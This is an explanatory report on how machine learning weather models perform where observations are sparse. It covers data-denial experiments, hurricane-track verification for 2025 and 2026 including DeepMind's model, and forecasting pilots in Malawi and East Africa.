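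Two other results suggest how ObsCast might behave with less data. Near the Canadian border, where it lacked continuous data on weather arriving from the north, its errors at longer lead times were substantially larger than HRRR's. In Europe, where only about 500 stations measured rain in the early years, it beat ECMWF's physics-based forecast of light rain for about nine hours when scored against its own analysis, but for only five when scored against stations. Its advantage was even shorter for heavier rain. Zhao and colleagues think the shortage of rain gauges probably contributed, and they expect that the system will need improvement where data are sparse.

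### Observation uncertainty and model uncertainty

*Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* tries to separate uncertainty due to missing observations from uncertainty due to the model itself in Aardvark, which originally produced only a single forecast. New stations should help when missing observations make a forecast uncertain, but better training may help more when the model is the main source of uncertainty.

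The researchers added random variation in two places. In the part of the network that reads the observations, they made seven slightly different versions of the starting state. From each one they ran seven forecasts, randomly switching off 5% of the connections in the part that moves the weather forward. The 49 forecasts form seven groups, and their total variance, the square of the spread, splits into two parts:

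total variance = variance between group averages + average variance within groups

Differences between the groups come from the starting state, and differences within a group come from the forecasting network. The starting state accounted for 13% of the variance one day ahead and 4% ten days ahead. These are minimum estimates. The one-day share rose to 25% in a variant that prevented the forecasting network from compensating for uncertainty in the starting state.

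The study then withheld the readings of IASI, an infrared satellite instrument that measures temperature and humidity at different heights. The variance from the starting state rose by 66 to 84% over the first four days, as it should when important information is missing. But the total variance changed by only −3 to +4%, because the starting state contributed little to it. Withholding weather balloon readings changed every component of the variance by about 1% or less.

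This is a mixed result for a warning service. The loss of the most influential instrument was detectable in one component, but the ensemble's overall spread hardly increased. If its errors grew after the loss, its probabilities would have become overconfident, but the experiment measured only spread, not error. It also withheld no weather stations, so it gives little indication of how much a new station in Africa would improve a forecast.

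The study scored forecasts at about 60 stations in West Africa and 30 in the Pacific. For unusually warm days in West Africa, the ensemble's highest relative economic value one day ahead was 0.37, compared with 0.06 for the original single forecast. Five days ahead, the values were 0.29 and 0.03. Average temperature errors in West Africa were about the same for both at most lead times, so the gain came mainly from the probabilities. In the Pacific, the ensemble also had more value for temperature, although its average forecast was up to 13% less accurate two to four days ahead.

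These figures do not show that Aardvark is ready for heat warnings. "Unusually warm" meant the hottest tenth of days at each station, most of which are not dangerous, and the test covered only 2018. It compared the new ensemble with Aardvark's own single forecast, not with the ensembles that weather services already receive. In the global comparison with ERA5, the new ensemble had a CRPS that was on average 71% higher (worse) than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble one day ahead, and 9 to 17% higher after ten days.

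### Does machine learning lose more skill when observations are sparse?

These experiments do not establish that machine learning skill falls at least as steeply as physics-based skill when observation coverage is cut. A direct test would withhold the same observations from both kinds of system and score both at the same independent stations. Zhao and colleagues cut the observations available to ObsCast but not those available to HRRR. The Aardvark study measured changes in spread instead of skill, and did not test a physics-based system for comparison.

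A machine learning model that reads observations directly may do badly with a pattern of gaps that was rare in its training data, and ObsCast's larger errors near the Canadian border are consistent with this. But most machine learning models start from the same kind of analysis as a physics-based model, so a missing station makes the starting state less accurate for both. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found that relatively large differences in the starting state grow at similar rates in both kinds of model. If errors from missing stations also do so, the two might lose similar amounts of skill.

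How much data on one variable improves a forecast's other variables may also vary between machine learning models. In *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency*, Diggikar, Halem and Raman (2026) did the reverse of a denial experiment by adding data. They let four models run freely for 30 days, until the forecasts no longer resembled the real weather. Over the next 30 days, they replaced the models' temperatures with reanalysis values every six hours and checked whether winds and other fields improved. The average impact of their temperature and wind insertions on the remaining fields was 52% for Prithvi WxC, a NASA and IBM model, 46% for Aurora, 43% for FourCastNet's second version and 20.5% for GraphCast.

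This test is harder in the tropics because temperature and wind are less closely linked near the equator. Aurora and Prithvi WxC still improved their tropical winds when they received correct temperatures. GraphCast became unstable when the researchers replaced temperatures at all 37 of its levels, and recovered only when they left out the top 11. These experiments used complete and nearly perfect temperature fields, which no network of stations can supply. But the models differed enough that a data-denial result for one should not be assumed to hold for another.

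### Outages and new satellites as distribution shifts

In conventional data assimilation, the analysis relies on the background forecast where an observation is missing, and the model's equations stay the same. By contrast, a network that takes observations directly as input has learned how readings from a particular set of instruments relate to the weather that follows. If one of those instruments fails, the network receives a combination of inputs that may have been rare or absent in training, so an outage can cause a distribution shift even in ordinary weather.

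A replacement satellite can have the same effect. If a new instrument reads half a degree warmer than the old one when measuring the same air, a conventional system can estimate the difference by comparing many readings with the background, but a network trained only on the old instrument may treat the difference as real warmth.

Xu and colleagues gave FuXiWeather2 each satellite's identity and viewing angle so that the network could learn separate corrections. They also used physical formulas to simulate what some newer instruments would have measured before June 2023, the end of the training period. The model can learn from these simulated readings, but they may lack faults that appear in the real ones.

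Training can also include deliberate gaps in the observations. ObsCast's analysis network was trained with some stations removed at random, and Aardvark receives the same signal for a missing satellite as for an area the satellite has not passed over. Neither method necessarily prepares a model for the loss of one instrument everywhere at once. ECMWF lists two related challenges for AI-DOP: handling planned and unplanned changes in the observing system, and checking the quality of readings as they arrive.

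Models that start from an analysis can also lose accuracy when their inputs change, as GraphCast did after the 2026 upgrade to ECMWF's system. ECMWF announces and tests its upgrades, but a broken cable at an island weather station may go unnoticed. A weather service could prepare for such losses by rerunning past forecasts without each important data source in turn and scoring them at its own stations.

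### Small errors and the spread of an ensemble

A disturbance as small as one unobserved thundercloud can grow quickly and eventually alter the weather over a continent. Physics-based models reproduce this butterfly effect, but Selz and Craig reported in 2023 that a machine learning model did not. Hassanzadeh and colleagues confirmed this with ensembles whose members started from almost identical states. The tiny differences between members grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two in ICON, a German physics-based model, but grew slowly in the machine learning models.

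The researchers trace this to training data that leave out small and fast motions. Pangu-Weather has four published versions, with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. With one-hour steps, small differences grew much faster, but forecasts stayed skilful for only 2.0 days, down from 9.3. Taking 24 times as many steps also gives the model's own errors more chances to build up, so this result alone does not establish the cause. Experiments with a simple mathematical model of the atmosphere, where the researchers could control exactly what the training data contained, also support their explanation.

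If the differences between ensemble members grow too slowly, the ensemble can become too narrow. Suppose a service issues a warning when the chance of reaching 42 °C is at least 10%. The average forecast is 40 °C, and the possible temperatures follow a normal distribution. With a realistic standard deviation of 2 °C, the chance is 16%, and the service issues a warning. If the ensemble's standard deviation is only 1 °C, the forecast chance is 2%, and the service issues no warning.

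Developers can compensate for the missing butterfly effect by adding randomness during the forecast, as the Aardvark ensemble does. Its spread was close to its typical error in the global average but somewhat too narrow at weather stations. A spread that comes mostly from added randomness may not widen when the starting state gets worse, which would explain why withholding the satellite instrument made so little difference. Hassanzadeh and colleagues leave open how the missing butterfly effect affects probability forecasts, particularly those several weeks ahead, which depend most on how differences grow.

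## Real-time results at large forecasting centres

Most tests of machine learning weather models use past weather, so the testers already know the outcome when they choose the model version, the storms and the score. Developers naturally publish the version that did best. Logging a forecast before the event prevents this kind of selection. It also ensures that the outcome was not in the training data and that the model used only observations available at the time.

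Real-time use also exposes failures that a study can exclude. In *Evaluation of Tropical Cyclone Track and Intensity Forecasts*, DeMaria, Franklin and colleagues (2024) tested four machine learning models on more than 1,200 forecasts from 2023. The first version of FourCastNet produced three forecasts with winds above 500 knots (930 kilometres per hour), about three times the speed in the strongest hurricanes. The researchers removed these three from their sample because any forecaster would have noticed the error, but an automatic alert system might not have.

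Tropical cyclones have the best real-time record. The US National Hurricane Center publishes the errors of its official Atlantic forecasts back to 1970, and since 2025 its forecasters have used machine learning models in their daily work.

### How the hurricane centre scores forecasts

Every six hours, the centre forecasts the position and intensity (highest one-minute average wind speed) of each active cyclone in the Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific, at eight lead times from 12 to 120 hours. After the season, it compares these forecasts with the best track, a record of each storm's position and intensity that the centre's specialists compile once the storm is over. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure and the results for 2025.

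The best track is an estimate too. The specialists smooth out short wobbles, so the eye of a strong hurricane may have been 5 or 10 miles from its best-track position. They also work for the same centre that issued the official forecast. This probably matters little for tracks. According to the Met Office's *Tropical cyclone verification northern hemisphere 2025*, using best tracks instead of real-time positions usually changes a season's average errors only slightly.

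Some storms are easier to forecast than others, so the centre also calculates skill against a simple statistical model called CLIPER5. This model predicts a storm's path from its current motion and the behaviour of past storms, without using data on the rest of the atmosphere. In 2025, its two-day forecasts had an average error of 191 nautical miles, compared with 53 for the official forecasts, giving a skill of 0.72. A similar model, Decay-SHIFOR5, is the baseline for intensity.

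Each table compares models only on forecasts that all of them made. Otherwise, a model that failed to run during a difficult storm would look better than one that ran and did badly. To be included, a model must also have been available at least two-thirds of the time at every lead time.

The centre's main comparison covers only guidance that forecasters could have had in time. The official forecast for noon UTC goes out at 3 pm, but the noon run of the Global Forecast System (GFS), the main US physics-based model, finishes at about 4 pm. Forecasters therefore use the 6 am run, which a program shifts to match the storm's observed position and intensity at noon. If the older run had the storm 30 kilometres too far west at noon, the program moves the rest of the track 30 kilometres east. The same rule applies to machine learning models because they have to wait for a physics-based system's analysis,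 as DeMaria and colleagues point out.

### The 2025 season

The centre issued 240 official Atlantic forecasts in 2025. Their average track error grew from 20 nautical miles (37 kilometres) at 12 hours to 162 nautical miles (300 kilometres) at 120 hours. The table compares the official errors with those of several models, in nautical miles. Its official errors differ slightly from the averages above because it includes only cases common to all the models.

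| | 12 hours | 24 hours | 48 hours | 72 hours | 96 hours | 120 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official forecast | 20.4 | 31.1 | 49.2 | 81.4 | 113.9 | 168.5 |
| Google DeepMind, ensemble mean | 19.6 | 26.4 | 41.4 | 66.5 | 111.7 | 173.1 |
| ECMWF, physics-based | 22.4 | 37.8 | 65.2 | 102.7 | 126.2 | 174.5 |
| GFS | 26.8 | 46.0 | 78.9 | 128.6 | 221.3 | 362.3 |
| CLIPER5 | 41.0 | 88.8 | 191.0 | 293.5 | 377.2 | 428.8 |
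| Number of forecasts | 193 | 170 | 135 | 103 | 78 | 59 |

Cangialosi and colleagues describe DeepMind's ensemble mean as slightly better than the official forecast from 12 to 72 hours. Its errors were 4% lower at 12 hours and 15 to 18% lower from 24 to 72 hours. The two were nearly equal at 96 hours, and the official forecast was slightly better at 120 hours. According to CIRA, a research institute at Colorado State University, the DeepMind model has the same design as WeatherNext 2.

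The comparison covers at most 11 named storms, because DeepMind's forecasts began after the first two. Successive forecasts of the same storm also tend to have similar errors. DeMaria and colleagues treat forecasts less than 18 hours apart as related, and by that rule the 103 three-day forecasts count as about 34 independent ones. The hurricane centre's tables include no margins of error.

Forecasters had DeepMind's output along with other information when they made the official forecast, so some of that forecast's accuracy may have come from the model. They also avoid large changes from one forecast to the next, because emergency managers can't reverse an evacuation every six hours. From 2023 to 2025, official four- and five-day track forecasts were more consistent than those of the leading models in the centre's comparison.

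In the eastern North Pacific, where the first five storms are missing, DeepMind and the official forecast were almost equal up to 36 hours. After that DeepMind's errors were lower, by 27% at 96 hours and 22% at 120. Its advantage grew at longer lead times here but shrank in the other ocean, so little can be concluded from any single column of the table.

Intensity was harder to forecast in the Atlantic that year. From 60 hours onwards, official errors were more than 40% above their five-year averages, but the baseline's errors rose more, by up to 90%, so official skill stayed near its record high. DeepMind's intensity errors were less than a knot lower than the official ones from 36 to 60 hours, equal at 72 hours and higher at the other lead times. In the eastern Pacific, the official intensity forecasts were better than DeepMind's at every lead time.

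ECMWF's physics-based model had almost no skill in forecasting intensity in the Atlantic and none in the eastern Pacific, so poor intensity forecasts are not limited to machine learning. The centre's forecasters rely more on regional physics-based models designed for hurricanes and on consensus forecasts, which combine several models.

Rapid intensification, a rise in wind speed of at least 30 knots in 24 hours, is the most dangerous kind of intensity change because it can turn a modest storm into a major hurricane overnight. The Atlantic had 23 episodes in 2025, which accounted for about 10% of all forecasts. For storms that intensified rapidly between 2023 and 2025, official forecasts had a higher hit rate than the models and a higher critical success index, which also penalises false alarms.

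That comparison leaves out storms that never intensified rapidly, so it misses any false alarms for them. The centre also ran a fairer test, comparing errors in all cases where rapid intensification occurred or was forecast. Official forecasts again had lower errors than the models at almost every lead time in the Atlantic. But DeepMind's model was available for only part of the last of the three seasons, so neither result shows much about how well it predicts rapid intensification.

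### Hurricane Melissa

Melissa became a tropical storm in the Caribbean on 21 October 2025. The winds that would normally steer it were weak, and the models disagreed about where it would go. Michigan Public (2025) reported that DeepMind's model was the one that correctly predicted both its path and its Category 5 strength.

*2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges* (Reinhart) describes the hurricane centre's public forecasts for Hurricane Melissa. Five days before landfall, when Melissa's winds were only 40 knots, the official forecast showed a Category 4 hurricane with winds of 125 knots over western Jamaica. The next day's forecast placed the storm within 11 nautical miles of its eventual position. Nearly three days before landfall, the centre predicted Category 5. Melissa struck Jamaica on 28 October with winds of 160 knots, equal to the strongest landfall on record in the Atlantic.

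DeepMind's model had the best track forecasts of any single model, and they were as good as the official forecasts or slightly better. For intensity, the official forecasts had lower errors than all of the guidance up to 96 hours. The popular account that the new model outperformed the others is therefore right about track, but it omits the forecasters' better predictions of wind strength. It is impossible to tell from the scores how much DeepMind's guidance helped the forecasters.

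DeepMind's forecasts of Melissa showed that a machine learning model can predict a Category 5 hurricane in real time. FourCastNet could not predict one when researchers removed strong cyclones from its training data. DeepMind's model had trained on a record of past cyclones that included many strong ones, so Melissa didn't test how it handles unprecedented weather.

Melissa is weak evidence about which model is better. The centre issued about 29 routine forecasts in the week before landfall, but they all concern one storm in one weather pattern. People also chose the case afterwards, because it was a disaster and the model had done well. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett, the centre's science and operations officer, called Melissa "just one example" and said that traditional models had done better in others.

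One storm can also distort a season's average. The Met Office's physics-based model had a five-day track error of 471 kilometres in the Atlantic in 2025, up from an average of 386 over the previous five years. The Met Office attributes the increase mainly to Hurricane Melissa. ECMWF also had trouble with the storm, although aircraft had measured it thoroughly. Its scientists ask in *Newsletter #186* whether Melissa was too small for their data assimilation to handle properly.

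According to Reinhart's preliminary figures, 93 people died despite good forecasts of the storm's wind and track. Of these, 45 died in Jamaica and 43 in Haiti, which the storm's centre never crossed. Track error does not measure how well a forecast predicts rain hundreds of kilometres from the centre.

### The 2026 season

The National Hurricane Center has not yet published its verification of the 2026 season. The error database on its *Forecast Verification* page ends with 2025, and last year's report came out on 30 March. Until the new report appears, the evidence consists of partial figures and results from individual storms.

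James Franklin, a former branch chief at the centre, calculated forecast errors up to 6 September for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific combined. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reported that DeepMind's model had the best track forecasts of any public model, with five-day errors up to 30% lower than the official forecast's. Its intensity forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones, and the most accurate intensity forecasts came from a consensus that corrects each model for its recent biases.

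These figures probably depend mostly on Pacific storms. Only one of the Atlantic's 10 named storms became a hurricane, and not until October, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026). Commander's *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over* (2026) reported 20 named storms in the eastern Pacific, eight of them major hurricanes. The centre's final figures will therefore be good evidence about the Pacific but weak evidence about the Atlantic.

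DeepMind's forecasts of Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to the Hawaiian island of Kauai in September, had the lowest track errors. But their predicted path jumped back and forth between runs, while the official forecast moved steadily east. In Franklin's view, the official forecast settled on the right track sooner. A county deciding whether to open shelters could reasonably have preferred the official forecast, despite its larger average error.

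The one Atlantic hurricane, Isaias, was a clearer success for DeepMind. Its model predicted landfall in the western Florida Panhandle from the start, while conventional models at first predicted a track towards southeastern Louisiana, according to *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026). On 7 October the National Hurricane Center moved its official track east, but not as far as DeepMind's (*NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East*, EconoTimes, 2026). Isaias came ashore near Destin, in the Panhandle, two days later.

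Forecasters who had followed DeepMind completely would have been right about Isaias. But they had to decide beforehand, with about one full season of evidence, and a model that is good on average can still be badly wrong about the next storm. DeepMind's success also does not extend to machine learning models in general, as Lowry (2026) points out in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, using a comparison of several models by HurriLab, a weather technology company.

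### Do the results hold in other oceans?

Cyclone models are easiest to start and to check in the Atlantic. American aircraft regularly fly into storms there that threaten land, measure the wind and pressure, and release dropsondes, small instrument packages that send back readings as they fall. These readings improve the analysis, the best track, and the hurricane centre's adjustment of older forecasts. In most other oceans, analysts have to estimate a storm's intensity mainly from its cloud pattern in satellite images.

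From 2021 to 2025, official Atlantic track forecasts were more accurate when US coastal watches and warnings were in force, and Cangialosi and colleagues believe that extra aircraft data explain the difference. That is plausible, but storms near the US coast may also differ from others in ways that affect forecast accuracy. For instance, official track errors are smaller for stronger storms.

Track results probably transfer better than intensity results to regions with sparse observations. DeepMind's track forecasts did very well in the eastern Pacific, where aircraft fly into far fewer storms than in the Atlantic. Large-scale winds steer cyclones, and global models represent those winds well. Satellites can also locate a clear eye accurately, so the positions used to verify forecasts of strong storms are fairly accurate everywhere. Wind speed near the eye is harder both to forecast and to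 measure.

DeMaria and colleagues tested GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and two versions of FourCastNet on northern hemisphere tropical cyclones from 2023. They ran the models from the GFS analysis and scored the forecasts using the hurricane centre's procedure. Apart from the first FourCastNet, the models predicted tracks about as well as ECMWF's physics-based model. But their intensity errors grew to about 40 knots after three days, and nearly every forecast storm was too weak. In the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, the researchers adjusted each forecast to the storm's observed intensity, but the models still did worse than the no-skill baseline.

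The researchers used a simple calculation to show how training on squared error could cause this. They described a cyclone's wind V at distance r from its centre as

V = Vₘ × (r / rₘ) inside the radius of strongest wind, rₘ

V = Vₘ × (rₘ / r)^0.5 outside it

Researchers started with a storm whose top wind, Vₘ, was 53 knots at a radius, rₘ, of 40 kilometres. They moved the storm by 15 kilometres, a typical growth in track error over six hours, and found the values of Vₘ and rₘ that minimised the squared difference from the original. The best fit was a weaker, broader storm. After they repeated this every six hours for five simulated days, the radius had roughly doubled, and the wind had fallen much as it did in the machine learning forecasts. The machine learning models weakened their storms faster in the first 12 hours, probably because ERA5's cyclones were already too weak.

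In the published version of the study, DeMaria and colleagues started the models from ECMWF's analysis instead of the American one. Track forecasts improved significantly, but intensity forecasts hardly changed. A better starting state therefore can't correct a model that has learned to blur storms. These were early models, and DeepMind's 2025 results show that a different design and different training data can largely solve the problem, at least in the Atlantic.

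That study pooled the northern oceans when it scored the models' unadjusted output, so it can't show whether intensity errors are larger in Asia than in America. McGovern and colleagues separated the hemispheres in a test on 98 cyclones that made landfall between 2020 and 2024. In the Eastern Hemisphere, which includes South Asia, East Africa and most of the western Pacific, the machine learning models had uniformly larger errors in wind speed at landfall than HRES. In the Western Hemisphere, they mostly predicted the storms' central pressure better than HRES did. Results for landfall location were mixed.

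The Eastern Hemisphere result is harder to interpret because the best tracks used to check the forecasts are uncertain. Random errors in them are unlikely to have produced the result, but a consistent error could have. If satellite estimates were too high, the scores of the models that forecast the weakest winds would suffer most. Agencies also define wind speed differently. The United States uses the highest one-minute average, while most other countries use a ten-minute average, which is roughly 10% lower. A storm of 100 knots by the first definition is therefore only about 90 by the second, a difference more than ten times DeepMind's largest advantage over the official intensity forecast in the Atlantic.

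The abstract of DeepMind's paper on WeatherNext Cyclones, reposted in Human Progress' *AI extends lead time for global tropical cyclone forecasts*, reports that the model gained an average of a day or more of lead time over leading operational models for cyclones worldwide from 2023 to 2025. This is encouraging, but a model with a good global average can still perform poorly in one ocean. The test is also partly circular wherever the storm intensities used for both training and checking came from satellite estimates.

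Some oceans also produce too few cases to check quickly. The table uses the Met Office's 2025 results for its physics-based model.

| Ocean | Storms and depressions | One-day forecasts scored | Three-day forecasts scored | Two-day track error (2020–24 average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North-west Pacific | 34 | 184 | 100 | 106 km (121) |
| North-east Pacific | 20 | 131 | 64 | 113 km (140) |
| North Atlantic | 13 | 99 | 62 | 118 km (109) |
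| North Indian | 5 | 16 | 2 | 169 km (96) |

Cyclones in the North Indian Ocean threaten the crowded coasts of India, Bangladesh and Myanmar, but the season produced only two three-day forecasts that could be scored. At that rate, it would take 31 years to collect as many as the Atlantic produced in one year. The large two-day error for the North Indian Ocean is based on only eight forecasts and may be partly due to chance. Countries south of the equator, such as Madagascar, Mozambique and Vanuatu, have even less evidence, because none of these evaluations gives separate machine learning results for the south-west Indian Ocean or the South Pacific.

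### Running both kinds of model in parallel

None of the large centres has replaced its physics-based model. ECMWF made the single-forecast version of AIFS operational in February 2025 and the ensemble version in July 2025, and runs both alongside the physics-based IFS. NOAA followed in December 2025 with a single-forecast model, AIGFS, and an ensemble, AIGEFS, which it runs alongside the physics-based GFS and its ensemble. NOAA also combines the physics-based and machine learning ensembles into a third product. When a model is operational, the centre runs and monitors it on a fixed schedule and supports its users, but the model isn't necessarily better for every purpose.

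The hurricane centre decides separately what its forecasters should use. Hogsett said the centre tested the new models with partners before using them for any operational decision. Forecasters then gained experience with them during the 2025 season and began to include them as guidance. Cangialosi and colleagues add that many of the models were still changing and forecasts from some did not reliably arrive in time.

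ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reported that AIFS had errors 5 to 15% lower than the IFS for most variables, up to 15 days ahead. AIFS was also substantially better at predicting cyclone tracks but tended to forecast storms that were too weak. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reported that in the 2025 season AIFS had lower track errors than the hurricane centre's official forecast, but essentially no skill for intensity. A service that adopted AIFS for its track forecasts would have needed another source for wind warnings.

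*AIFS-TC* (2026) presents a simple correction for this weakness, and ECMWF introduced it in August 2026. In tests on storms from 2025, the correction cut the intensity error of the single forecast to about a third, according to Local 10. A season of real-time use is still needed to confirm that result, and the correction doesn't yet apply to the ensemble.

Parallel running lets a centre compare the two kinds of model on the same days. ECMWF summarises such comparisons in scorecards, which are grids with a row for each variable and region and a column for each lead time. A coloured mark in each cell shows which system did better and whether the difference was statistically significant. A forecaster can see, for example, that a model is better for wind at high altitude but worse for temperature near the ground, which a single average would hide.

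The Met Office's cyclone report uses different measures and so far covers only its physics-based model. One measure is the detection rate, the share of cases in which the model still contained the storm. Track errors cannot be calculated for missing storms, so without the detection rate, a model that lost difficult storms would appear more accurate. The report also splits track errors into distance along the storm's path and distance to the side. In the north-west Pacific, four-day forecasts lagged the real storms by an average of 146 kilometres. With that lag, a typhoon moving at 20 kilometres per hour would arrive about seven hours earlier than forecast, which could leave an evacuation unfinished.

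A second benefit comes from combining the models. If two forecasts have the same typical error s, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the typical error of their average is

s × √[(1 + ρ) / 2]

If two models each have a typical error of 100 kilometres and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of their forecasts has a typical error of 87 kilometres. If the correlation is 0.9, the error is 97 kilometres. A new model can therefore improve a consensus without being the best model in it, provided that its errors differ enough from those of the others. When DeMaria and colleagues added their four machine learning models to a consensus of physics-based ones, the five-day track error fell by 11%. Official five-day forecasts have improved by about 2% a year since 2001, so the reduction equals more than five years of improvement at that rate. Adding the same four models made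 the consensus forecast of intensity worse at every lead time.

Running AIFS and the IFS in parallel is a weaker safeguard where observations are sparse. If ECMWF's analysis misplaces a storm that no aircraft or ship has measured, both models start with the same error. A forecaster who took their agreement as confirmation would be too confident.

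## Trials in weather services with few observations

Large centres have the computers, staff and observations to compare two kinds of model every day. Malawi's weather service, the Department of Climate Change and Meteorological Services (DCCMS), has far less. It has no weather radar and relies heavily on satellite products, according to DCCMS's *The Zanyengo E-Newsletter* (2026). The *EW4ALL 2027 Last-Mile Implementation Roadmap* (2026), a plan for improving warnings in Malawi, lists 28 of the country's 100 weather stations as operational. In 2025 DCCMS began testing a machine learning model that can run on a desktop computer in its own offices.

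### A Norwegian model in Malawi

The model is Bris, which the Norwegian Meteorological Institute (MET Norway) developed from ECMWF's AIFS. Bris covers the globe with a stretched grid, which has small boxes over one region and large ones elsewhere. In the Norwegian version, the boxes are 2.5 kilometres wide over the Nordic region and 31 kilometres wide in the rest of the world (Nordhagen, Haugen and Ingstad, *High-Resolution Probabilistic Data-Driven Weather Modeling with a Stretched Grid*, 2025).

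*Bris and Forecast-in-a-Box*, a MET Norway presentation by Østvand, Futsæter and colleagues, describes how Bris was trained and then adapted for Malawi. Its developers trained it first on 43 years of ERA5, then on about three and a half years of newer analyses from ECMWF for the globe and from a higher-resolution physics-based system for the Nordic region. For Malawi, they changed the grid to cover that country. As a starting state, they used ECMWF's global analysis converted to the new grid, a step that adds grid points but no observations.

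The model's fine-scale training therefore came from Nordic weather, which has little in common with thunderstorms over Lake Malawi. In spring 2026, Østvand and colleagues presented adding Malawian data as a future step. In November, ECMWF's *Forecast-in-a-Box* (2026) described the current version as tuned for Africa "using local expertise", but named no local data.

Forecast-in-a-Box is the ECMWF software that runs the model. It fetches the starting state, computes the forecast and draws the maps. A ten-day forecast for Malawi takes 19 minutes on a high-end desktop computer and 2 minutes on a data-centre chip. The only outside data the system needs is ECMWF's analysis, according to the conference abstract *Forecast-in-a-Box* (Carton de Wiart, Cook and colleagues, 2026). It can't start a new forecast without an internet connection.

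Running the model is much easier than changing it. A full retraining of Bris takes 24,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, according to *Enhancing a high resolution data-driven weather prediction model with surface descriptors* (2026). On a single chip, that would be almost three years. DCCMS can produce forecasts on its own, but would need its partners to correct a fault that the model learned in training.

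### What the Malawi results rest on

In *AI for EW4All in Malawi*, Mtilatila and Skålin, the heads of the two weather services, reported an early finding that the Malawian version of Bris was "comparable to IFS and AIFS". It seemed to forecast normal conditions well, but its forecasts of extremes needed improvement. The partners' accounts don't include a score or the number of stations or days compared. Some similarity was likely in any case, because Bris is derived from AIFS and all three models start from an ECMWF analysis.

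The partners had planned a fuller test, which CREWS, an international fund for warning systems in the poorest countries and small island states, described in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Early Warnings for All (EW4All)* (2025). On a budget of $250,000, they would run Bris beside traditional models in June and July 2025, score the forecasts in August and September, and write an evaluation report. But southern Africa's rainy season runs from October to April, so even perfect records from June and July would have contained very little of the heavy rain that the warnings are for.

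The partners' accounts instead describe two episodes of severe weather. Cyclone Jude struck southern Malawi on 11 March 2025, when a power shortage had stopped DCCMS from running COSMO, its regional physics-based model. Østvand and colleagues report that the ensemble version of Bris seemed to capture the storm's rain better. The pilot began in April, so these Bris forecasts were produced after the storm, and they don't show that forecasters would have received a useful forecast in time. The power shortage does show the appeal of a small system, because a battery could probably keep a desktop computer running.

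In the second case, heavy rain in December 2025, the model spread the rain over too large an area, its winds may have been too weak, and its temperature forecasts were worse than the developers had first thought. Sparse data in Malawi may not be the only reason for the weak winds. Nordhagen and colleagues found that, in its home region, the model put Storm Dave's strong winds in the right place but underestimated their peak.

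Some official statements go further than this evidence. WMO's *CREWS Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Early Warnings for All (EW4ALL) Malawi Project* (2026), a factsheet, lists improved forecast accuracy among the project's outputs but gives no figures. MET Norway's *Successful completion of the AI for EW4All Pilot Project in Malawi* (2025) announced the end of the first phase, also without scores. Østvand and colleagues, who built the system, were more cautious, calling the results promising but writing that the model needed improvement, especially for extremes, and that "more systematic evaluation is needed". The firm results so far are the running times and the system's operation at DCCMS since February 2026. It runs with a single ensemble member, so it doesn't yet give forecasters probabilities.

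MET Norway's researchers also used interviews, focus groups and storyboarding to ask DCCMS forecasters what they expected of the new model. Abdel-Fattah, Østvand and colleagues report in *Advancements in AI-based weather forecasting are a double-edged sword* that the forecasters saw many benefits but also needs that better technology alone would not meet. The department's priorities were maintaining instruments, managing the data from them, and linking forecasts to the weather's likely effects on people. Mtilatila and Skålin were also concerned that when forecasts become cheap to make, more organisations can issue them, and the public may receive conflicting warnings.

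In July 2026 the department was still checking the model against conventional ones, especially for heavy rain, according to WMO's *Key Takeaways from the Learning Session* (2026). By November, ECMWF had completely redesigned the software and was about to release a second stable version. Østvand, the project manager, said the model was "good enough for this pilot". Lucy Mtilatila, the director of DCCMS, said she looked forward to making it operational, so it was not yet in operational use.

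SOFF is spending $3.84 million to rehabilitate stations at Mlowe, Kasungu, Ngabu and Bilira and to restart weather balloon launches, DCCMS reported in its March newsletter. That is about 15 times the budget of the model pilot. The new observations will help both to start forecasts and to check them.

### Trials elsewhere in Africa

Three other projects have tested machine learning or very short-range forecasts in African weather services, and each used a different kind of evidence.

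| Trial | Weather tested | Ground truth | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malawi pilot | Two severe episodes described, in March and December 2025 | Not stated | Developers' and forecasters' judgement |
| East African rainfall project | Two separate years, between June 2023 and September 2025 | Satellite estimates | CRPS, compared with climatology |
| ANDeL, West Africa | Past rainfall | Satellite estimates | Hit rate and critical success index, up to 150 minutes ahead |
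| Southern African testbed | October 2024 to April 2025, with 74 events | Satellite products, some gauges and residents' reports | Forecasters' verdict on selected cases |

The East African project has the strongest numerical evidence. It began in 2023 with money from Google's charitable arm, according to *Strengthening Early Warning Systems for Anticipatory Action*, by the World Food Programme (WFP). WFP's partners are the University of Oxford, the Kenyan and Ethiopian weather services, and ICPAC, a regional climate centre in Nairobi. Together they developed the neural network that corrects ECMWF's rainfall ensemble. The corrected forecasts beat climatology for all seven days tested.

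Cooper and colleagues trained the network on data from 2018 to 2021 and tested it on two later years. They finished training before the second year's data existed, so they could not have adjusted the network to suit that year. Testing on that year was therefore almost as strict as testing in real time. It also showed that some local results, such as an improvement in western Ethiopia, may not be robust.

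The network also takes far less computing to change than Bris, because it only corrects an existing forecast. Training one version takes one to three days on a single chip. When ECMWF's data no longer included one of the network's inputs in its original form, the researchers retrained the network with a substitute, and its skill stayed the same. A regional centre could plausibly do this kind of retraining itself.

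Accounts differ on how far the services have adopted the network. Cooper and colleagues write that the services have used it routinely for three years. But Machio (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Transform Climate Forecasting and Early Warning in Eastern Africa?*, writes that they were still testing it before full operational adoption in July 2026. Machio calls early results "encouraging" but gives no figures. Both accounts can be true, since forecasters may consult a model every day before their service formally relies on it.

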